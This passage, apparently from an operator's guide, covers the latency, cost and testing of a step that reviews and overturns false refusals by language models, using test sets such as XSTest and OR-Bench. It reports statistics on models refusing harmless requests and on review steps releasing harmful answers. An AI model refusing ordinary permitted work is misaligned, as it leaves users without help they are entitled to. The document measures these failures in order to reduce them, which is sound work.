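| Llama-3.2-3B | 661 ms | 2 ms | 1% | about 240 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 896 ms | 87 ms | 11% | about 790 ms |

For the two Qwen models, a second response took nearly as long as an average first response, which is consistent with the formula. Llama's figure is based on about four regenerations, too few to conclude much from.

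The measurements exclude the verifier's time because Chang and colleagues had computed its scores beforehand. RISA's verifier reads a hidden state that the model produces anyway, so *v* is probably small, but an operator who uses a separate guard model has to add the time of that call. The timings are also averages over a batch of prompts, not the wait for any one user. Each regeneration added about 250 tokens under a limit of 256, so most of the second responses were probably cut short, and full answers would take longer.

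How often responses are regenerated depends heavily on the traffic. Qwen3-4B regenerated its responses to 42% of the OR-Bench look-alikes but to at most 2% of the requests in any harmful set. At 790 ms each, regenerations would add an average of about 330 ms per request if all traffic consisted of such look-alikes, and 4 ms if 0.5% of requests in ordinary traffic led to one.

The two-stage rewrite that Kwon and colleagues tested needed an average of 1.614 model calls per input on harmful requests. The average would be lower in a product where fewer requests triggered the rewrite, falling to 1.01 calls if only 1% did.

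### Reasoning first or reviewing afterwards

When a model reasons about harm before it answers, the added time is

$$u \times n \times \tau$$

where *u* is the share of requests that trigger the reasoning, *n* is its length in tokens and *τ* is the time per token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured 9.8 ms per token for Llama-3-8B and 99.2 ms for Llama-3-70B. At these speeds, a 60-token explanation takes 0.6 seconds on the smaller model and 6 seconds on the larger one.

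An instruction in the system prompt triggers reasoning on every request (*u* = 1), while models trained to reason only about sensitive requests have a much lower *u*. If 5% of requests trigger reasoning on the smaller model, it adds an average of 30 ms per request, the same as reviewing 1% of requests for 3 seconds each.

The two designs distribute the delay differently. With review after a refusal, nearly all users notice no delay, but the few whose requests are reviewed wait for a refusal, a check and then a second response. Refusals are usually short, and the system can cancel the first response once it recognizes one, so these users usually wait much less than twice as long as they would for a normal answer. An operator can also combine the designs. Reasoning that prevents some false refusals lowers *s*, but it saves time overall only if it is short or rare.

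### Holding back streamed text

Most chat products stream their responses, so the operator has to hold back some text to keep the user from reading a refusal that the system may replace. This delays the first word the user sees.

*ADTGuard* (2026) reports base timings of 104 ms to the first token and about 19 ms for each later token, with a 1,000-token prompt. The table uses these timings to estimate the delay from holding back different amounts of text, excluding the time for the check itself.

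| Text held back | Time to first word | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 s | The user may see a refusal that the system then replaces |
| First 10 tokens | 0.3 s | Enough for many stock openings, but not for late refusals |
| First 64 tokens | 1.3 s | Covers nearly all the late refusals that Howard and colleagues found |
| Full response of 512 tokens | 9.6 s | The detector can read everything, but the product no longer streams |

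Holding back the opening of a response delays the first word for every user but need not delay the end, because the model keeps writing during the hold. For most products, a short hold is the better compromise, and the operator can accept that a refusal that starts after the hold will occasionally appear on the screen before an answer replaces it.

A detector that continues checking a response after the opening has to keep up with the model. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a safety guard scores one token while the model generates the next, so it adds delay only if its step takes longer than the model's. The guard took 23.7 ms per step when serving 64 responses at once. That would be fast enough for a model like the Llama-3-70B above, but would more than double the time between tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from different test systems.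 *ADTGuard*, another guard that runs alongside the model, increased the time to the first token from 104 to 127 ms and the total time by about 12%.

Checking in larger pieces helps if the checks overlap with the writing. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for a response of *N* tokens in *M* pieces, at *v* tokens per second and *D* seconds per check. If the model pauses for every check, the total time is

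$$T_{\text{pause}} = \frac{N}{v} + M D$$

If it writes the next piece during the check, the total is

$$T_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N}{M v}\right) + D$$

When a guard checks a 160-token response in 16 pieces, at 36 ms per check, pausing generation for each check adds 576 ms. Running the checks while the model keeps writing adds only the final 36 ms, provided that the model takes at least 36 ms to write the ten tokens in each piece. At 19 ms per token, it takes 190 ms. Such guards look for harmful text, but the arithmetic is the same for a refusal detector.

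When a classifier blocks a request before any output and Anthropic's servers transfer it to a fallback model, the stream doesn't open until the fallback attempt starts. According to Anthropic, the time to first byte therefore includes the time spent on the declined attempt. Later turns that go straight to the fallback model avoid this delay.

### Why switching models loses the prompt cache

A model has to process the whole conversation before it writes a word. Providers can store the result in a prompt cache, and later requests that begin with the same text can reuse it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* reports that this saves up to about 97% of the cost and about 60% of the latency for long prompts.

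A second request to the same model can use the cache if the beginning of the prompt stays the same. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the order of the cached text as tools, system prompt and messages. Adding a reconsideration prompt to the system prompt therefore changes the text before the conversation and loses the cached messages. Placing the instruction after the user's last message keeps them. Removing the refusal doesn't affect them either, because the refusal comes at the end.

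Each model has its own cache, so a transfer to another model starts without one. Suppose a classifier blocks Claude Fable 5.1 in a coding conversation of 100,000 tokens, and the fallback model is Claude Opus 4.8. At Anthropic's list prices, reading the conversation from Fable's cache costs 2.5 cents. Writing it into Opus's cache costs 62.5 cents, while reading it from an existing Opus cache would cost 5 cents. The missing cache therefore adds 57.5 cents, before any charge for Opus's output.

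Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes how the company refunds this difference. The blocked response carries a credit token, the operator's code returns it with the retry, and Anthropic bills the retry as if the conversation had been on the fallback model all along. Server-side fallback and Anthropic's code library do this automatically. Custom code has to meet several conditions:

- The retry must arrive within five minutes and go to a permitted fallback model.
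- The system prompt, messages, tools and other settings that shape the prompt must match the blocked request exactly. The one exception is a retry that continues a partial response.
- Batch jobs and blocks on Claude Haiku 5.5 carry no credit.

Under the second condition, an operator can't combine the credit with a rephrased request or an added reconsideration prompt. A refusal that the model itself writes also comes with no credit, because the token comes in the `stop_details` field, which is empty for ordinary text. An operator who forwards such refusals to another model pays full price for the new cache.

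The credit refunds money but doesn't reduce latency, because the fallback model still has to process the conversation from the beginning. This takes longer as the conversation grows. *ADTGuard* reports a base time to first token of 25 ms with a 128-token prompt and 203 ms with a 2,048-token prompt.

### Paying for the blocked attempt

Whether a blocked attempt costs anything depends on when and why it was blocked. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic did not charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. Anthropic has since started billing for such blocks in three categories: biology, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It says it measures few false positives in these categories. Cybersecurity blocks remain free if they occur before any output.

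A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier pays for both the blocked request and the fallback answer. If the block arrives partway through a response, the customer pays for the input and any output already produced, whatever the category of the block. Every attempt also counts against the rate limit of the model that ran it, even if the attempt isn't billed.

### An example with 100,000 requests a day

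If the 100,000 requests in the earlier example arrive in one day, the first pass refuses 1,940 that day. The system sends each refused request back to the same model, which then answers 811 of them, including 792 harmless ones, and refuses the other 1,129 again.

Assume the model takes 0.1 seconds to start and 20 ms to generate each token. An answer has 300 tokens and a refusal has 40. A classifier takes 25 ms to check each finished response, and the product doesn't stream responses.

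| What happens | Requests | Time without review | Time with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers at once | 98,060 | 6.1 s | 6.1 s |
| The model refuses twice | 1,129 | 0.9 s | 1.8 s |
| The model refuses, then answers | 811 | 0.9 s, for a refusal | 7.0 s |

The second responses take 3.07 seconds on average, so the formula gives

$$25\ \text{ms} + 0.0194 \times 3{,}070\ \text{ms} \approx 85\ \text{ms}$$

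On average, review adds about 1.4% to the response time. When the system overturns a refusal, the user waits 7.0 seconds, 0.9 seconds longer than for an immediate answer. In the worst case, a long first response ends in a refusal and a full answer follows, so the user waits about 12.2 seconds.

A verifier that sent back only the 811 requests that end in answers would reduce average latency by about 10 ms, minus its own running time. The saving is small because repeated refusals are short.

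A reason-first prompt that added 60 tokens to every response would make each user wait 1.2 seconds longer, 14 times the average delay from the review. It would also use 6 million extra output tokens a day, compared with about 288,000 for the second responses. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, the extra tokens would cost $120 a day, compared with about $6 for the second responses.

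The operator also pays for the model to read the prompts again. If each prompt has 2,000 tokens, this costs about $16 a day at the full input price of $4 per million, which is more than the second responses cost. Reading the prompts entirely from the cache would cost less than $1. But caching prompts only for this purpose would lose money, because writing to the cache costs $1 more per million tokens than ordinary input. Caching all 100,000 prompts would add $200 a day to save about $15. Caching makes sense only for text that many requests share or for conversations that continue.

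Only 0.8% of the requests in this example are refused and then answered, so even the 99th percentile of response times might not show their delay. The operator should record the times of reviewed requests separately. A time limit on the review would cap the worst-case delay, and the user would receive the original refusal if the second response wasn't ready.

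## Testing a review step before using it

Before launch, the operator has to measure how many false refusals a review step fixes and how many correct ones it overturns, because both numbers depend on the model, the wording of the step and the requests the product receives.

### Choosing paired requests

The best way to test a review step is with pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful, that differ as little as possible, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" If the review step overturns both refusals, it only makes the model more willing to answer.

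XSTest has 250 harmless requests, with 25 in each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, video games and historical events. Röttger and colleagues wrote them by hand, then changed them as little as possible to make 200 harmful counterparts. Every request is a single short question in English. The researchers caution that a good score on XSTest doesn't prove a general strength, although failures do reveal a weakness.

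Current models rarely refuse XSTest's safe requests. At least four of the 21 open models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited refused none of them, and none of the five models in *ORFuzz* (2025) refused the Python question. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest achievable score and too close together to tell apart. A saturated benchmark leaves a review step almost no false refusals to fix. XSTest's harmful half is still useful for checking that the step leaves correct refusals alone.

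OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 harmless requests in ten categories and 600 harmful ones. Cui and colleagues had the model Mixtral write harmful requests and rewrite each into five harmless look-alikes. A panel of three models voted on whether each was safe. The hard subset contains about 1,000 requests that at least three large or recent models refused. Llama-3.1-70B refused only 3% of this subset, while Claude Opus 5 and its classifier together stopped nearly a quarter, so the subset's usefulness depends on the system being tested.

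Some of OR-Bench's "harmless" labels are wrong. In a check against expert labels, the panel that assigned them passed 16% of harmful requests as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of requests were harmful before the panel screened them, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be. These mistakes are more concentrated in the hard subset, because it contains only requests that models refused. If models refused 90% of the mislabeled requests and 10% of the rest, about one in seven requests in the subset would be harmful. *DDOR* (2026) found a mislabeled request there about how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records.

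Human raters in *ORFuzz* judged about half of the supposedly harmless OR-Bench requests toxic. They may have been too strict, since Cui and colleagues found that non-expert workers labeled less accurately than their panel. But if a toxic request is labeled harmless, the test will count a correct refusal as an error and its reversal as a success. The operator should therefore check by hand every "harmless" request that the first pass refuses.

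MS-XSB, the set of scenario-based requests from Yuan and colleagues, tests longer conversations. It has 30 scenarios, such as a magical world, with 20 requests each. Every request is safe within its scenario, so the set can't test whether a review step releases harmful ones. Yuan and colleagues tested four open models dating from June 2024 to January 2025. The best, DeepSeek-R1, fully answered 70% of the requests in the first five turns and 56% over all 20, which leaves plenty for a review step to fix. Nobody appears to have published scores for current commercial models.

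The way MS-XSB supplies context may cause some of these refusals. The model sees the scenario's description only in the first turn. After that, it receives the new request and up to four of its previous responses. By turn 20, its context may no longer show that a question about suffocating someone concerns magic. An operator who uses the set should include the description in every turn.

Two newer test sets produce more refusals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, had one model write requests that seemed harmful while another challenged them, and human annotators checked the 1,100 requests in the test set. On average, the same models refused 40% of FalseReject's requests, 12% of XSTest's and 6% of OR-Bench's. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, repeatedly altered harmless requests and kept the versions most likely to trigger refusals to build a test set of 582. Both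 sets are good sources of refusals, but their refusal rates don't predict those of ordinary traffic.

None of these sets covers a particular product well, so the operator should also write pairs from its own logs. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides a model. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions at different risk levels. Only the target protein changes between versions, from an ordinary human protein to, for example, a bacterial toxin. The researchers also checked that the versions had similar lengths and that no technical term appeared at only one risk level, which helps stop a verifier from scoring well on style alone.

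### Four arms on the same refusals

The test compares four arms, which differ only in what happens after a first-pass refusal.

| Arm | After a refusal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The refusal stands | The starting rates |
| Plain second sample | The same model receives the same request again | How many refusals change by chance |
| Reconsideration prompt | The model receives the request with the new instruction | The effect of the wording, compared with a plain second sample |
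| Gated version | The model receives the instruction only if the verifier clears the request | The effect of the verifier |

The operator can run all four together:

1. Send every request once, at the temperature the product uses, and save the response.
2. Run the product's own detector to find the refusals.
3. For each refusal, collect a plain second response and a response to the reconsideration prompt. Treat the earlier conversation the same way in both.
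4. Score each refused request with the verifier. The gated arm uses the reconsideration response if the verifier clears the request and the original refusal if it doesn't.
5. Judge the final responses in all four arms without showing the judge which arm they came from.

All arms share the same first responses, so random variation in the first pass can't make one arm look better than another. The gated arm also needs no new responses from the model.

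Without the plain second sample, an operator would credit the reconsideration prompt with fixes that happened by chance. The test uses requests that the model has just refused, including some that it refuses only half the time. The model would often answer those on a second attempt, whatever the prompt's wording. Suppose the model falsely refuses 100 requests on the first pass, a plain second sample fixes 15 and the reconsideration prompt fixes 40. The wording then accounts for about 25 of the 40 fixes.

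The overall refusal rate can stay stable even when responses to individual requests vary by chance, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku refused 96.2% of the hard subset at temperature 0 and 95.5% at temperature 1. But when Larsen repeated harmful requests five times at temperature 1, the response category changed at least once for 12–24% of them, depending on the model.

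A single run may misrepresent an arm of the test. One response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matched the result of repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Weidener and colleagues used five responses per request at temperature 0.7. Responses to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so five of them don't count as five requests.

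### Judging the final responses

The judge should be separate from the run-time detector. It has to recognize refusals and also check the new answers, because an overturned refusal is a success only if the new answer is both safe and useful.

Chang and colleagues measured the Safe Helpfulness Rate, the share of harmless requests that receive a safe and responsive answer. They also tested a method that suppresses refusals inside the model. Qwen2.5-3B then refused none of the OR-Bench requests, but only 56% of its responses were safe and helpful. A test that counted only refusals would have given this method a perfect score. The 256-token limit on responses may have lowered the helpfulness rate, so an operator should test with the product's normal limit.

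Tests of a review step should count partial answers separately. On FalseReject, DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5% of the requests, but the figure rises to 99.7% if safe partial answers are included. A partial answer is a success for the review step only if it contains what the user needed. For example, general advice about Python processes is not a success if the programmer needed a command.

Automated judges are less reliable on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models to measure how often the tested models refused harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two judges' results had a correlation of 0.99 for refusals but only 0.36 for unsafe answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found a rate of unsafe answers of 1.12% and the other found 0.11%. People should therefore read every harmful request whose refusal the review step overturns,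 which is feasible because there should be few.

### Comparing two arms with a paired test

Because every arm receives the same requests, the operator can compare the arms request by request. If both arms fix a refusal, or neither does, that request doesn't show which arm is better, so McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the arms differ.

Suppose that, of the 100 false refusals in the earlier example, both arms fix 10, only the reconsideration prompt fixes 30, and only the plain second sample fixes 5. If the arms were equally good, each of the 35 differing requests would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 is

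$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{35}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{35} \approx 0.00002$$

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. Pairing also reduces the number of requests needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that the paired test needed fewer items than the number given by a formula for separate samples, by a median factor of 2.15.

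The operator also needs to know how large the difference is. A paired bootstrap estimates this by drawing thousands of random samples of requests from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference for each sample. Each request keeps its results from both arms. The middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval.

An operator who tries several prompts or models should correct for the number of comparisons, since one of them may look good by luck. Chang and colleagues used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows. The confidence interval for the rise in Qwen3-4B's false refusals on XSTest was 2 to 11 points, which excludes zero, but the corrected *p* was 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.05. The operator should also choose the wording and thresholds using one set of requests and run the final test on another.

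### How many requests the test needs

The number of refusals matters more than the number of requests. If the first pass refuses 5% of 200 harmless requests, the review step has only ten cases to work on. Even if the reconsideration prompt fixes five of them and a plain second sample fixes none, McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.06. (Chang and colleagues had even fewer in one subset, with two refusals.)

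The next table assumes a 5% false refusal rate and a step that fixes 60% of the false refusals in the test.

| Harmless requests | False refusals | Fixed | 95% interval for the true share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 6 | 26–88% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 45–74% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 50–70% |

A harder test set produces the same number of refusals with fewer requests. At the refusal rates that *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports for recent commercial models, XSTest's 250 harmless requests would produce about one to seven refusals, while FalseReject's 1,100 would produce about 170 to 500.

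On the harmful side, the operator wants to show that the step almost never overturns a correct refusal. Seeing no such error in a small test proves little. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent refusals is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* is 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

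To support a 1% bound on the error rate, the operator therefore needs about 300 harmful requests that the first pass refuses, and the review step must overturn none of those refusals. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the test needs about 316 of them. XSTest's 200 are too few, since even no overturned refusals would only bound the error rate below about 1.5%. OR-Bench's 600 are enough. If the step overturns one refusal, the operator needs 473 refusals to support the same 1% bound.

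The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Three hundred blunt requests for bomb instructions would reveal little about how the review step handles harmful requests that closely resemble legitimate ones, so most of the harmful set should be requests of the latter kind. The 1% limit may also be too loose. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests a day, a review step at that limit would let through about ten harmful ones.

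### Monitoring after launch

The operator can first run the review step on live requests without showing users the new responses. This shows how often the step would act, and people can read its answers before any user does. After launch, the operator should track four things.

In the example of 100,000 daily requests, the share reviewed is 1.9%. A sudden drop in this share may mean that the model refuses less, or that it now words its refusals differently and the detector misses them.

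**Share overturned.** The step overturns 811 of the 1,940 refusals, or 42%. With this many reviews, chance would rarely move the daily share by more than about two percentage points. In a product with 20 reviews a day, the share could easily move by 20 points, so the operator should look at monthly figures. Separate figures for each topic also help, because a rise in the share overturned matters more for questions about weapons than for questions about programming.

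The log should record which model wrote each final response, along with the versions of that model, the reconsideration prompt and the verifier, so that the operator can trace a change in the results to its cause.

People should read random samples of both overturned and upheld refusals. In the example, 19 of the 811 overturned requests are harmful, so a daily sample of 100 overturned requests would contain about two harmful ones. Of the 1,129 upheld refusals, 198 are false, or more than one in six. A smaller sample of responses classified as answers can reveal refusals the detector missed, especially if it favors short responses and those after which the user immediately rephrased the request.

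The operator should also rerun the fixed test regularly, with both harmless and harmful requests. When the *BioTIER* (2026) researchers retested four leading models on their set of biology tests in July 2026, the share of harmless requests that each model answered had changed by no more than about two points. On the requests that the models should refuse, the results for three of the four had changed by 12 to 28 points, which an operator who repeated only the harmless half would have missed.

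### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The reconsideration prompt fixes no more refusals than a plain second sample | The wording has no effect, and the fixes come from chance |
| The verifier clears many requests, but few receive answers | The model repeats its refusal; a restated request or another model may work better |
| The false refusal rate falls, but the share of safe and useful answers doesn't rise | The second responses are evasive or incomplete |
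| Users report refusals that never went to review | The detector misses their wording, or a classifier blocked the request |
| The reconsideration prompt overturns many harmful requests, but the gated version doesn't | The wording presses for an answer, and safety depends on the verifier |
| The test goes well, but audits find many errors | The test requests differ from live traffic, or some of their labels are wrong |
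| The share overturned changes suddenly | Someone updated the model, prompt or verifier, or users began sending different requests |
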